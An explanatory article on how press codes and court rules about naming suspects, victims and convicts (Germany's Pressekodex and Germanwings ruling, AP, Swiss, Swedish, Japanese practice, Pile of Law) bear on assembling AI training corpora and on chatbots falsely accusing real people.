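# What newsroom rules on naming people imply for AI training data

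## How news about people becomes training data

News organisations in many countries follow rules about whether a story may name a criminal suspect, a victim, or someone convicted long ago. Many courts have their own rules about naming people in published judgments, and some newspapers remove names from old stories on request. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text that include news reports and court decisions. Chatbots have also falsely described real people as criminals. This raises the question of whether the people who assemble training text should protect names much as newsrooms do, and whether that would reduce false accusations.

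An invented case helps show how a name gets from a newspaper to a chatbot. A weekly paper in a small town reports that Edmund Tarrowby, a 24-year-old roofer, has admitted stealing lead from a church roof, and that the magistrates fined him. The story names and quotes the churchwarden who found the damage, and it carries the byline of the reporter who sat in court. It therefore names three people within a few lines of describing the theft, though only Tarrowby committed it.

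### Into the web crawl

Once the story is on the paper's website, a web crawler (a program that visits pages and saves copies) may find it. Much of the text used to train language models comes from the crawler run by Common Crawl, a nonprofit foundation that has been building a free public archive of the web since 2007, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. Its main crawl runs about once a month. The August 2026 crawl took two weeks and collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (roughly, websites), according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

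Common Crawl runs a second, continuous crawler for news because, according to its *News Crawl* page, a monthly schedule suits developing stories badly. In *Infini-News*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) processed everything this crawler collected between August 2016 and April 2026 and counted 1.357 billion articles. The crawler finds stories through feeds and sitemaps, the machine-readable lists of new articles that many news sites publish. About two-thirds of the 103,052 web domains in the archive rank below the million most popular sites, so even a small-town paper can be included.

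Three-quarters of the articles carry a byline, so a court reporter's name appears alongside the crimes the reporter covers. That can matter, as when a chatbot presented the German court reporter Martin Bernklau as the culprit in crimes like those he had written about. The University of Graz's *INFINI-NEWS Corpus*, the downloadable form of the collection, stores each article as one row, with columns for the text, byline, web address, time of capture and a topic label such as crime and law. No column records what role each named person played in the story or how the case ended.

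Publishers can use a file on their sites called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. The news archive's yearly intake fell from 201.9 million articles in 2022 to 120.3 million in 2025, and Lazzaroni and colleagues suspect that a wave of these blocks starting in mid-2023 caused the drop. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, have opted out of Common Crawl. In June 2026, a trade body for digital publishers sent the foundation a cease and desist letter, according to Tobitt's *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026).

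A paywall may give less protection than it seems to. Many news sites send the full article to the browser and only then check for a subscription. Common Crawl's crawler never runs that check, so it captures the whole text, according to an investigation by The Atlantic summarised in PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Common Crawl says The Atlantic's article makes several false and misleading claims. This dispute is about publishers' control of their own text and doesn't involve Tarrowby or the churchwarden. The Graz researchers likewise let news outlets ask to be excluded from future releases, but describe no such option for people named in the articles.

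### From the crawl to the training corpus

Developers filter a crawl heavily to produce a training corpus, the collection of text from which a model learns, and most of them don't publish their methods. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods used for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers began with 104 Common Crawl releases running to the end of 2024.

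| Stage of the Olmo 3 web data | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw pages | 252.6 billion |
| After filters for spam, length, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Those 3.15 billion web pages supply 76.1% of the final mix, measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

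The report about Tarrowby would probably pass the first filters, since it is ordinary English prose of a normal length. If several sites carry near-identical versions, the procedure is meant to keep only the most recently crawled one, though older copies can remain in the crawl. A classifier then scores each page for quality. In one example, Ettinger and colleagues discard the bottom 40% of pages on a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times. The story might therefore be left out, included once, or included several times.

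In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens by format and, separately, by topic. News articles made up 9.0% of the corpus and pages on crime and law 3.1%, with court reports counted in both. Comment sections and forums, where people often discuss the news, made up another 8.3%. Both quality filters that Wettig and colleagues examined reduced the share of news articles, one of them to 3.9%. Ettinger and colleagues trained their classifier for Olmo 3 on some of the same examples of good text as that harsher filter, so it probably reduced the share of news too. With trillions of tokens, even a small share still includes a great many stories.

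The Olmo 3 team screened one part of its corpus, the PDF documents, for personal information. It removed files that tie medical, employment or similar details to an individual, unless the file was of a type "intended for public dissemination". Under this rule, a bank statement would be removed but a conference paper that lists its authors' employers would be kept. The main steps for web pages include no such screen. Even with one, a crime report would pass, because newspapers publish crime reports for the public to read. The test does not cover whether the public still needs the name twenty years later.

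### What training leaves in the model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model gets a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training procedure compares the prediction with the real token, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the real token more likely next time. When the model trains on the report about the church roof, the adjustment makes "Tarrowby" a little more probable after "Edmund", and words about theft a little more probable near both names. The procedure does not save a copy of the report. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and processed about 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining run, more than 170 for each parameter, so it can hardly store all of that text word for word.

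A model can, however, memorise some of its training data, meaning that it retains specific content and can reproduce it, sometimes verbatim, when a prompt supplies the right context. Bouché and Steketee (2026), in *Journalism as Data*, a legal study of licensing deals between publishers and AI companies, review the technical literature and report that memorisation increases with the size of the model and the length of training, especially for names and other uncommon sequences. They add that researchers still understand it poorly. A model is therefore more likely to memorise an unusual name like Tarrowby's than a phrase about the weather. But it could retain a name without retaining the right facts about it. It might in principle keep the link between the churchwarden, the church and the theft, but lose track of who stole the lead.

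Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer who wants a model to summarize news well might use several thousand articles, each paired with a good summary. Names in those articles also leave traces in the model's parameters. These traces are harder to remove than to add. Bouché and Steketee write that to significantly change what a model learned in pretraining, a developer would essentially have to rebuild it from scratch.

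### The live search

The same report can also reach a chatbot without training, through retrieval, in which software fetches documents when someone asks a question. If a user types "Who is Edmund Tarrowby?", the software searches an index of web pages or news articles, finds the report, and adds its text to the question. The model then writes an answer from the combined text, and its parameters do not change.

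So a name that a developer has removed from the training corpus can come back through a search. Retrieval can also pick up a newspaper's corrections to a story once the index is updated, whereas a model trained on the old version keeps whatever it learned. Bouché and Steketee cite evidence that retrieval makes answers more accurate, though it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. A model given the report can still mistake the churchwarden for the thief. Someone who sees only the answer often cannot tell whether the error came from training or retrieval, and Bouché and Steketee found that public documents on the licensing deals do not make clear which techniques the companies use.

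### Ways and places to protect a name

Newsrooms, courts and search engines have several ways to protect a name, and people often confuse them. Anonymisation removes names and other details until nobody can work out who the person is, as in "A man admitted stealing lead from a church." Pseudonymisation replaces the name but leaves other details, as in "Edmund T., a 24-year-old roofer", which hides him from strangers but hardly at all from his neighbours. In delisting, a search engine drops the page from the results for "Edmund Tarrowby", but the page stays online and a search for the church may still find it. In unpublishing, the newspaper deletes the story or removes his name from it after publication.

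A crawler gathering training data directly from the newspaper's site will collect a delisted page like any other. Unpublishing the page keeps the name out of later crawls, but not out of earlier ones.

Someone can keep a name from a chatbot at three points, the earliest of which is the source text. If the newspaper never prints "Tarrowby", no crawl, model or search can take the name from that story, but the editor has to decide before anyone knows how the text will be used.

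*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection for training a Dutch language model in which software automatically replaces personal details. The team checked 100 documents by hand and found that the software had replaced some things that were not personal but had missed no personal details. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if it was random, the software could still miss personal details in as many as 3 of every 100 documents, which in a collection of millions would leave tens of thousands of people exposed. The team also turned entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, into sentences, and left out every person without a Wikipedia page. This crude test of prominence resembles the line newsrooms draw between public figures and everyone else.

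The last point at which a provider can act is the model's answer. It can block a name in its chatbot's replies, or train the model to decline questions about private people's criminal records. These measures cover both what the model memorised and what a search brings in. However, a block doesn't change the model's parameters, and training the model to decline changes them without necessarily erasing what it memorised. Both measures protect Tarrowby only in that provider's product, and anyone with an openly released model can run it without them.

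### One story, or millions

An editor applies a newsroom naming rule to one story for a paper's readers. The editor knows who Tarrowby is and what he did, and can weigh his interests against the town's. Corpus curation, the selection and cleaning of training text, controls how millions of stories are copied into a system that answers questions about anyone. Curators write rules that software applies to billions of pages, and they don't read the stories one by one.

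The audience differs too. A reader in the town came across the report among other news the week it appeared, whereas a chatbot's user can start from the name, decades later and in another country, and ask what the man has done. Lazzaroni and colleagues' index can search ten years of news for an exact phrase in under a hundredth of a second. They concede that gathering public articles at this scale "shifts what is practically accessible", and they release the full text only to academic researchers. This change in access counts against the reply that the story was already public. It does not show that newsroom rules would work in a corpus, since those rules depend on an editor's judgment of each case.

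Naming rules deal mainly with accurate information that a newsroom could print but chooses to withhold. At fifty, Tarrowby may want to rent a flat without the church roof coming up. His name is correctly linked to the theft, but he objects that the link is old and that people give it too much weight. If a chatbot calls the churchwarden a thief, she can object that the claim was never true, and no editor ever had to decide whether to print it. This error is role confusion, in which one participant's part in an event is given to another. A chatbot might instead blame the theft on a different Edmund Tarrowby, which is a namesake error, or make an accusation with no basis in any text.

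Thorough removal of names would keep the true association out of the model's parameters, at least. Whether it would prevent a false one depends on where the falsehood comes from. If the model links the churchwarden to the theft because her name appeared beside it in the training text, masking her name could help. If the model generates a false crime for someone who barely appears in the corpus, there is little to mask. Removal could also do harm. Had the magistrates acquitted Tarrowby, a model would need the report of his acquittal to answer correctly, but that report would also have his name next to the word "theft", so his name would be removed from it.

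## When press codes allow a suspect to be named

The paper in Tarrowby's town printed his full name because British local papers normally do. If he had stripped the lead from a church in Bavaria, the local paper would more likely have called him "Edmund T." or "a 24-year-old roofer". Editors in both countries follow press codes, ethical rules that the profession writes for itself and that are mostly not legally binding. The codes differ on whom a paper may name, and any corpus built from the world's news includes articles written under all of them.

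### The German test

Germany's code sets out the weighing in unusual detail. The Deutscher Presserat (German Press Council), a self-regulatory body run by press associations, maintains the code and rules on complaints about newspapers, magazines and their websites. It has no authority over broadcasters and cannot impose fines. Its sanctions, in increasing order of severity, are a notice, a disapproval and a reprimand (Rude 2015, *Unglücksopfer sind keine Personen der Zeitgeschichte*). It normally names the publication only when it issues a reprimand.

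The current version of the Deutscher Presserat's *Publizistische Grundsätze (Pressekodex)* (2025) dates from 19 March 2025. Under Section 8, on privacy, it is the job of the press to report crimes, investigations and trials, in which the public has a legitimate interest. A report may identify someone, whether by name, photograph or other revealing details, only if the public's interest in the information outweighs that person's interest in protection. Mere appetite for sensation doesn't count as public interest. If the two interests weigh the same, the report must not identify the person. Where a paper has to anonymise someone, the anonymisation must be effective.

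Guideline 8.1 applies this test to suspects and offenders alike. An editor weighs the strength of the suspicion, the gravity of the accusation, the stage of the proceedings, how well known the person already is, the person's earlier conduct, and how hard he or she has sought publicity. The public's interest usually prevails in five situations:

- The crime is exceptionally serious, or special in its kind or scale.
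- The alleged act is connected with the person's office or role in society, or contradicts it.
- A celebrity's alleged act is connected with the celebrity's position, or contradicts his or her public image.
- Someone committed a serious crime in full public view.
- Investigators have issued a wanted appeal.

If there are concrete signs that a suspect was not criminally responsible, for instance because of a severe mental illness, a newspaper should not identify him. The English translation, the German Press Council's *German Press Code* (2017), blurs two of these points. It renders the wanted appeal as an application for an arrest warrant, and the lack of criminal responsibility as being "incapable of committing a crime". A developer who wrote a filter from the English text would get both wrong.

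Tarrowby would probably stay anonymous under this test. The suspicion is very strong because he has confessed, but nobody outside the town has heard of him and the theft is minor. An editor might argue for naming him if the parish had hired him to mend that roof, since the theft would then contradict his role, and the argument would be even easier to make if he were the mayor.

The churchwarden would stay anonymous too, because papers should not normally name witnesses or relatives who have nothing to do with the matter. Victims get special protection because readers rarely need to know who a victim was to understand what happened. A paper may name a victim who is a public figure, or any victim if they or their relatives have consented. Readers should not normally be able to identify anyone under 18 in a report of a crime or accident.

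Newspapers may generally name judges, prosecutors, lawyers and expert witnesses who are doing their jobs, and they also print the reporter's byline. A German court report that follows the code can therefore give the full names of the judge, the defence lawyer, a psychiatrist and the journalist within a few lines of a murder, but only an initial for the murderer. Human readers can easily tell who is who because they know how courts work. A model learns from which words appear together, and here none of the full names near the crime is the murderer's. There is no evidence in the code on whether this makes role confusion more likely. But Martin Bernklau, the court reporter whom a chatbot presented as a criminal, worked in Germany, where this convention applies.

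When a newspaper returns to an old case, it should generally leave out the offender's name and picture to protect what Germans call resocialisation, the offender's return to ordinary life. This interest grows with every year since the conviction. The Deutscher Presserat reprimanded the website of the tabloid Bild for breaking this rule. To mark the release of a psychological thriller, the site had tracked down and named the real people behind the thriller's fictional murderer, whose own crimes were decades old. Since 1973, German courts have similarly barred reports that identify prisoners close to release, according to Nieman Lab's *Tell-all crime reporting is a peculiarly American practice* (2021).

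A suspect's youth can be reason enough not to identify them, even when the charge is murder. In March 2015 the Deutscher Presserat found a serious breach in Bild's coverage of a 16-year-old on trial for murder. Bild had published his first name, surname initial, age and home town next to a photograph that showed his face.

The preamble to the code now covers artificially generated content, which the 2017 version did not mention. A German newspaper that prints a chatbot's false accusation is as responsible for it as if a reporter had made it up. This duty applies to those who have committed to the code, so a developer who trains a model on that newspaper's stories does not have it unless the developer signs up too.

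### The Germanwings ruling

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 4U9525 deliberately crashed it in the French Alps, killing himself and the 149 others on board. Two days later the prosecutor's office in Marseille held a press conference. French officials spelled out the co-pilot's name, as Frank (2015) recalls, and German editors had to decide at once whether to print it in full or shorten it. Some papers printed "Andreas Lubitz" and explained their choice to readers. Others, Rude notes, deliberately left the name out.

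About 430 people complained to the German Press Council about coverage of the Germanwings crash, more than about any other event since the council's founding in 1956. Most objected to the media naming and picturing the co-pilot. *Germanwings-Beschwerden* (Deutscher Presserat, 2015) sets out the council's reasoning, which shows how the test works on a hard case.

The committees first considered the scale of the act, which they thought was unique and which favoured publication. They then looked for reasons to keep him anonymous. His surname, together with his home town and the fact that he had also lived with his parents, would lead readers to the parents. The committees accepted this, but only for the surname itself. They also considered the special restraint that the code requires for suicides, but decided that the 149 other deaths outweighed it. Finally, they considered whether the papers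 had condemned him too early. Papers could assume that he had crashed the plane on purpose from midday on 26 March, when the prosecutor presented the findings from the voice recorder, so a paper that named him that morning had a weaker case than one that waited until the evening.

Foreign media had already published the name, but the council did not treat this as decisive, because German papers must follow German standards. It took the same view in Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Verstöße gegen Persönlichkeitsschutz* (2026), a ruling on a young firefighter who died after a call-out. The fire brigade had put his name and photograph on its website, but this did not amount to his relatives' consent, so the council reprimanded Bild's site for publishing his picture.

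The council rejected complaints against Bild, and in comparable cases against 16 other publications, for naming the co-pilot. It was much stricter about the victims and the people close to him. It reprimanded Bild for repeatedly showing and naming victims, among them a teacher, since dying in a crash had not made her a public figure. Bild had also printed a school class photograph with the faces blurred, but people who knew the school could still recognise the class. The council reprimanded the Rheinische Post, a regional daily, for a story about the co-pilot's partner that left out her full name but gave enough details for a wider circle of people to identify her. It issued a disapproval to Bild's website for mentioning his parents' occupations, and another to a different paper for a photograph of the parents' whole house and its surroundings, although it had accepted pictures of just the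 entrance.

The ruling therefore allowed the press to print one surname, from one afternoon onwards, and left the code's protection of the partner, the parents and the passengers in place. Pseudonymisation failed in the partner's case even though the paper had not printed her surname in full, so masking software that replaced surnames with labels would have fixed nothing. Rude describes a similar failure after the crush at the 2010 Love Parade festival in Duisburg, which killed 21 people. A regional paper's site gave only a first name and an initial for two of the dead, but readers complained that one first name was so unusual that anyone could find the woman online.

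Outside Germany, most editors saw no dilemma in naming the co-pilot. British and American outlets gave his full name, and many also ran profiles of the dead passengers with names, ages and photographs, including people whom German papers could have named only with consent. In Switzerland, a single reader complained to the press council, arguing that the Tages-Anzeiger and the NZZ am Sonntag had pilloried a dead man and his closest relatives by printing the co-pilot's full name (Schweizer Presserat, 2017).

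### Defaults in other countries

Sweden's *Code of Ethics for the Press, Radio and Television* sets a similar default. Editors should leave out a name that could cause harm unless the public interest obviously calls for it. If they leave out the name, they should also leave out pictures and details such as occupation, age or nationality that would identify the person. This can produce stiff prose. The Local (2006), an English-language news site in Sweden, joked about having to write of "the 33-year old, who was 32 when he committed the crime". It still followed Swedish practice, but went as far towards naming people as it could.

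How editors apply the Swedish rule depends partly on current public concerns. In Medieombudsmannen's *Årsberättelse 2022* (2023), the media ombudsman reports that gang shootings had made it easier to justify naming gang leaders, provided the outlet has solid evidence of their position. Some outlets had argued that a crime is reason enough to name the offender. The ombudsman replied that it seldom is, because strong public interest in a crime may not extend to the offender's name. Of the 540 complaints that year, 90 concerned the publication of a name and 59 concerned identification without one, though a complaint could fall into more than one category. The ombudsman also reminded outlets that they need evidence for each new accusation against someone with a criminal past. A chatbot that adds an invented fraud to a real burglar's record breaks that rule.

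Dutch news organisations typically print a suspect's first name and an initial. No law requires this, and some websites don't follow the practice, as Patterson explains in Columbia Journalism Review's *How much do we need to know about domestic terrorists?* (2021). The Swiss public broadcaster's rules are newer and more explicit. Under SRG SSR's *Naming names in criminal proceedings* (2026), its journalists withhold the names of suspects, offenders and victims as a matter of principle. They may make exceptions for an overriding public interest, for prominent people, for people who agree, for a name so well known that leaving it out would confuse the audience, and for stories that make no sense without it, such as one about the president of an association for road accident victims who causes a crash while drunk. As in Germany, the use of a name by other media is not enough to justify using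 it. Once an offender has atoned for an old offence, journalists should generally stop connecting the person with it.

In Britain, newspapers usually name adults once the police have charged them. Naming them earlier is legally riskier, because the UK Supreme Court held in 2022, in a case against Bloomberg, that people under criminal investigation can generally expect privacy before charge. The law gives complainants in sexual cases lifelong anonymity and normally stops reporters from identifying children in youth courts. The Editors' Code, which most national newspapers follow, extends the protection for children to those who have been arrested but have not yet appeared in court.

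The ethics code of the Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, says members should "consider the implications" of identifying suspects before they are charged and think about the permanence of what they publish, but it sets no default against naming. The Associated Press (AP), the largest American news agency, went further in June 2021, when it stopped naming suspects in short items about minor crimes that it was unlikely to follow up. Many of these items ran only because they were odd. Daniszewski explains in *Why we’re no longer naming suspects in minor crime stories* that the agency often did not know whether the charges had later been dropped or the suspect acquitted, while the item stayed online and made it hard for the person to find work. The AP also stopped running police photographs with these items and linking from them to stories that name the suspect. It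 still names suspects in serious crimes such as murder, and the policy does not cover fugitives.

The AP's rule is narrower than the German one and has a different basis. German editors consider whether the public needs the name, while the AP considers whether it will report how the case ends. The AP's test matters a good deal for training text, because an arrest report with no follow-up is accurate when published but may mislead indefinitely afterwards.

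Japanese outlets normally name adults on arrest. They attach the word for "suspect" to the surname and change it to "defendant" after indictment, so the label shows the person's legal status. They usually name people killed in crimes too, though families sometimes object. After the arson attack on the Kyoto Animation studio in 2019, police withheld most of the victims' names for weeks while many relatives objected to their release, and major outlets printed the names once police released them. The law bars reports that identify offenders under 20, but since April 2022 outlets have been allowed to name 18- and 19-year-olds after an ordinary criminal indictment.

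The table gives the usual starting point in each country. Editors everywhere make exceptions, and the Swiss row applies only to the public broadcaster.

| Country | Suspects | Convicted people | Victims | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Withhold unless the public interest outweighs | Same test; protection grows with time | Withhold without consent, except for public figures | Withhold under 18 |
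| Sweden | Withhold if naming could harm, unless the public interest is obvious | Same | Weigh carefully, with the greatest consideration | General rule applies |
| Netherlands | First name and initial | Same | Case by case | At least as protective as for adults |
| Switzerland (SRG SSR) | Withhold | Withhold; drop the link to old offences | Withhold | General rule applies |
| United Kingdom | Name once charged | Name | Name, except in sexual cases | Withhold in youth courts |
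| United States | Name; the AP omits names in minor one-off items | Name | Usually name, except in sexual cases | Usually withhold, less often in adult courts |
| Japan | Name on arrest | Name | Usually name | Withhold under 20, with an exception at 18 and 19 |

### What journalists told Fullerton and Patterson

*Murder in our midst*, by the media ethics scholars Romayne Smith Fullerton and Maggie Jones Patterson, is the fullest comparison of these habits. The project began in the Netherlands. In April 2009 a man drove a car at the royal family during a parade in Apeldoorn and killed seven spectators in front of live television cameras. He died the next day. The news agency ANP still referred to him only as "Karst T.", and when Patterson visited its newsroom with students soon afterwards, she wanted to know why.

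Over the next ten years, the two studied ten countries in Western Europe and North America. As Fullerton describes in Canadaland, they read each country's media law and ethics codes, chose provocative, high-profile cases and read samples of the coverage. They then interviewed nearly 200 people, including crime and court reporters and editors. They sorted the countries into three groups. The Netherlands, Sweden and Germany are Protectors, where mainstream media rarely give a suspect's full name. The United States, Canada and Great Britain are Watchdogs, where names and personal details can be published, according to Western News (2020). Portugal, Spain and Italy are Ambivalents, whose position is summed up in the book's table of contents as "The Commitment to Maybe".

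Few of the journalists realised that practices differed abroad. When a Dutch editor learned how much American reporters publish about people under arrest, she asked, "Why would you do that to someone?"

Journalists in the Protector countries gave Fullerton and Patterson three main reasons for withholding names. They worried about the person's family, especially children, who had done nothing wrong. They wanted to preserve the presumption of innocence for people who had not been convicted. They also believed offenders who had served their sentence should be able to start again. Concern for the family applies however guilty the person is, so it covered even Karst T., who had confessed to the police before he died.

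The Watchdogs name suspects mainly as a check on the police. American reporters told Fullerton and Patterson that nobody should trust the police with the power to arrest people in secret, and a published name makes an arrest hard to hide. They also thought that close reporting on offenders could help citizens judge public policy. Most regretted the harm to suspects and their families but accepted it as a consequence of open justice. Fullerton and Patterson attribute the split to trust in institutions. Dutch, Swedish and German citizens largely trust their governments and courts, while Americans are wary of theirs. The two scholars do not argue that either approach is better.

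Accuracy can also be a reason to name people. A vague description spreads suspicion over everyone who fits it. If a town has only three young roofers, "a 24-year-old roofer" casts suspicion on the other two as well. A name without further details can do the same to people who share it. In 1940 the English Court of Appeal upheld a libel claim by a Harold Newstead of Camberwell, in London, after the Daily Express had reported the bigamy conviction of another Harold Newstead of Camberwell. The reporter's copy had included the bigamist's occupation and address, but the paper had left them out. The case suggests that the age, occupation and address which American papers often print do some good as well as harm, and that software which strips such details but leaves the name could make namesake errors like this one more likely.

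The study is good evidence of how journalists justify what they do, but weaker evidence of how often they do it, since interviews and selected cases cannot give a rate. Counting is also difficult. Oehmer (2021) devised a scale for measuring how far Swiss court reports identify the people in them. At the lowest level, a report uses only a label such as "the defendant". At the middle level, it gives a first name and an initial, which let people close to the person recognise him. At the highest, it gives a full name, or a first name together with details such as occupation, home and workplace, which let strangers recognise him. Two people coded the same material with this scale and reached an agreement of 0.73. On a stricter measure that allows for chance, their agreement was 0.57, below the 0.67 that researchers commonly want. If two trained readers with a codebook often disagree about whether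 a report identifies someone, a filter making the same judgement for billions of pages will make many debatable decisions.

### What a corpus takes over

Patterson's article for the Columbia Journalism Review gives the Apeldoorn driver's full name, Karst Tates. In a corpus that includes both this article and the ANP's reports, the same man appears with an initial in Dutch and a surname in English. Both sources mention the same date, town and royal bus, so a model could in principle connect the two names. A Dutch user who asks about the attack might then get the surname that the Dutch agency withheld. The case of Andreas Lubitz is similar, but German papers disagreed about naming him, so both the initial and the full name can appear in German.

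In 2009, few people in the Netherlands learned the driver's surname, Patterson writes, especially if they relied on the ANP. The name stayed little known because most people read the news in their own language, from outlets that mostly shared a convention, even though not every outlet in the world followed it. Keeping a name out of a corpus would require every outlet to withhold it, because one story that prints the name is enough to put it there. That story may come from abroad or from a domestic site that doesn't follow the code. Samnytt, the outlet that the Swedish media ethics board censured most often in 2022, left the self-regulation system that December, but leaving did not stop crawlers from visiting its pages.

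A developer who copies whatever each outlet printed therefore follows, in effect, the most permissive rule available for each person. The developer would probably argue that the name was already public. The German Press Council gave that argument little weight in the Germanwings case, and SRG SSR doesn't let its journalists rely on it either. But both rules concern what an editor chooses to publish, and neither binds a company in another country that collects text. An American developer could also fairly reply that the *New York Times* isn't bound by the German code.

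The mixture also distorts who appears as a criminal. People who wrote to the AP asking it to remove old stories had often been arrested for minor drug offences, such as possessing a small amount of marijuana, Daniszewski told Fullerton and Patterson for their Nieman Lab article. Some had never been convicted. The AP had sent their full names to news sites across the United States, while a Dutch or Swedish killer may appear in his own country's press only as an initial or an age. In a corpus of both, a full name can be linked more strongly to the word "arrested" for an American caught with marijuana than for a European who committed murder, because the link depends more on where someone was arrested than on what he did.

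The AP's new policy reduces this only for later stories. Stories it sent out before June 2021 contain names it would now omit, and local papers that reported the same arrests follow their own rules.

Some safeguards in the codes also depend on how a newspaper keeps its files. A German paper that corrects a story online must link the correction to the original and keep a record of the correction for as long as it stores the corrected data. In a collection that stores each article as a separate row, as the Graz news corpus does, a correction published on its own page becomes another row with no link to the false report. German newsrooms that pass personal data to one another must attach a note limiting its use to journalism. That rule covers exchanges between newsrooms, so a crawler collecting published stories receives no such note.

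## How courts publish judgments, and what model builders learned from them

Courts also publish text about people accused of crimes, and their rules on names vary as much as newspapers' do. If Tarrowby had appealed against his fine, an English court would normally have put his name in the title of its judgment, while a German court would have shortened it to "T." or replaced it with "the defendant" before releasing the text. Developers like judgments because they are long, carefully written and often free to reuse. Judgments also record who did what and how the case ended, which many arrest reports don't.

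### Courts that take names out

Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court hears 7,000 to 8,000 appeals a year and anonymises the rulings it publishes. Software suggests which words to mask, and staff make the final choice. Since 2021 the court has also used AI to check the result, according to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence*. *Anonymity at Risk* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) reports that, over about ten years, Switzerland registered at least 18 name-change requests made after someone had re-identified a convict.

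Germany's Federal Administrative Court held in 1997 that courts must publish decisions worth publishing, because judgments develop the law and citizens need to be able to know and criticise it. But courts must normally anonymise the decisions first, partly to protect the presumption of innocence and an offender's return to ordinary life, which the German press code also protects. Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit's *Veröffentlichung von Gerichtsentscheidungen* (2026), a report by a working group of Germany's freedom-of-information commissioners, adds that an outsider who asks for a criminal judgment must show a legitimate interest in it.

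Preparing and checking one judgment for publication can take up to three hours, and German courts publish few of them. In 2023 and 2024, excluding local and criminal courts, the share published ranged from 1.5% in Rhineland-Palatinate to 5.6% in Bavaria. Higher administrative courts published 67.3%. A corpus of German judgments therefore contains a great deal about planning law and very little about theft.

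Strictly speaking, German courts mostly pseudonymise judgments rather than anonymise them. A judgment has to include the facts of the case to be useful to lawyers, and people who know those facts can often identify the parties, as heise online's *Anonymization error* points out.

### Courts that print names, and their exceptions

American federal courts, by contrast, make the parties' names public by default in civil cases and the defendant's name in criminal ones. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) compares these rules with those of Germany, China and Canada. Virtually every system it examines hides the identity of minors, and none normally lets courts publish dates of birth, bank account numbers or identity numbers. American federal courts also redact home addresses in criminal cases.

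Beyond these fixed rules, an American litigant can ask the judge for an exception. A judge may let someone sue as "Jane Doe", which courts generally allow when a party alleges a sexual assault. A judge may also seal a record so that the public can't read it. Some agencies make exceptions for whole classes of people, such as veterans, whose benefit decisions are published under pseudonyms. But federal courts almost never remove a criminal case from the public record, however minor or old it is.

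English courts also name the parties by default, under the principle of open justice. A judge can withhold a name when the proper administration of justice requires it, and judgments about children's welfare usually use initials instead of names. Besides the protections already mentioned for sexual-offence complainants and for children in youth courts, a judge in an adult criminal court can ban the press from identifying a child defendant, victim or witness. The judge can also postpone reports of one trial so that they don't prejudice another. A postponed report becomes lawful once the order ends, so the date of a crawl can matter.

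Most trials for serious crimes in England end with a jury's verdict. Juries give no reasons, so there is no written judgment on guilt to publish. Defendants' names therefore reach a training corpus mainly through the news, even though English courts are willing to name them.

### Canada keeps judgments away from search engines

Canada compromises between openness and privacy. The Canadian Legal Information Institute (CanLII), a nonprofit funded by the country's law societies, puts judgments online for free with most parties' names in them, but tells outside search engines not to index them. Lawyers can still find a case on CanLII's own site, but an employer who types a job applicant's name into Google won't normally come across that person's divorce.

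Globe24h, a website in Romania, undid this arrangement. It copied Canadian judgments, let search engines index them, and charged people who wanted a case taken down quickly. One man, whom the Federal Court of Canada calls A.T., found that a search for his name brought up a labour board decision about him.

In January 2017 the court ruled for A.T. It held that Canadian privacy law applied to the site even though its owner was in Romania, and it did not accept that the site was journalism. The fact that the judgments were already public did not excuse the site, because the law allows reuse of court records without consent only for purposes related to why they are public. The court ordered the site to remove Canadian decisions containing personal information and awarded A.T. 5,000 Canadian dollars.

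Globe24h made money from people's embarrassment, so the ruling doesn't decide whether a developer may train a model on the same judgments. It does support the view that making a public record easier to find by name, as a chatbot might, can harm the person named.

### Pile of Law

Henderson and colleagues asked whether developers could borrow the courts' rules. They collected about 256 gigabytes of English-language text from 35 legal and administrative sources. American court opinions and filings make up most of it, along with statutes, contracts, agency decisions, Canadian appeal judgments and a few rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. They included no British judgments from BAILII, the main free archive of British and Irish cases, because its terms forbid storing copies.

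Henderson and colleagues looked at five well-known pretraining papers, including the one on GPT-3, and found that none described a filter for sensitive personal information. Courts and legislatures, meanwhile, had been weighing privacy against openness for decades, in public and with opponents arguing each side. The resulting rules may not be the best possible, but Henderson and colleagues think they are better than improvised ones, so there is "no need to reinvent law".

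They recommend that developers remove minors' names, dates of birth and identity numbers everywhere, since the legal systems they compared broadly agree on these. In their view, American court rules can serve as a minimum because they favor openness the most, while removing every name would be closer to the German rules. They add that a developer may still need to remove details from a page that is already public, since many of the courts' rules apply to information that anyone could find elsewhere.

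Fixed rules can't capture a judge's decision to let someone use a pseudonym, so Henderson and colleagues tried to learn such decisions from examples. They used decisions from the American Board of Immigration Appeals, which prints some applicants' full names and replaces others with initials. They split the decisions into paragraphs, masked the words that referred to the applicant, and trained a small language model to predict from the remaining text whether the board had used initials. The model reached an F1 score of about 80% on paragraphs held back from training. F1 combines the share of the model's pseudonym predictions that were right with the share of real pseudonyms it found.

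To test what the model had learned, the researchers added a sentence to short biographies from another dataset. A sentence about seeking asylum or suffering torture made the model more likely to recommend a pseudonym, while one about committing a crime, violent or not, made it less likely. This fits the federal regulations, which protect asylum applicants but allow disclosure in connection with criminal proceedings. A separate analysis of vocabulary gave more mixed results, with some terms indicating a criminal proceeding associated with pseudonyms.

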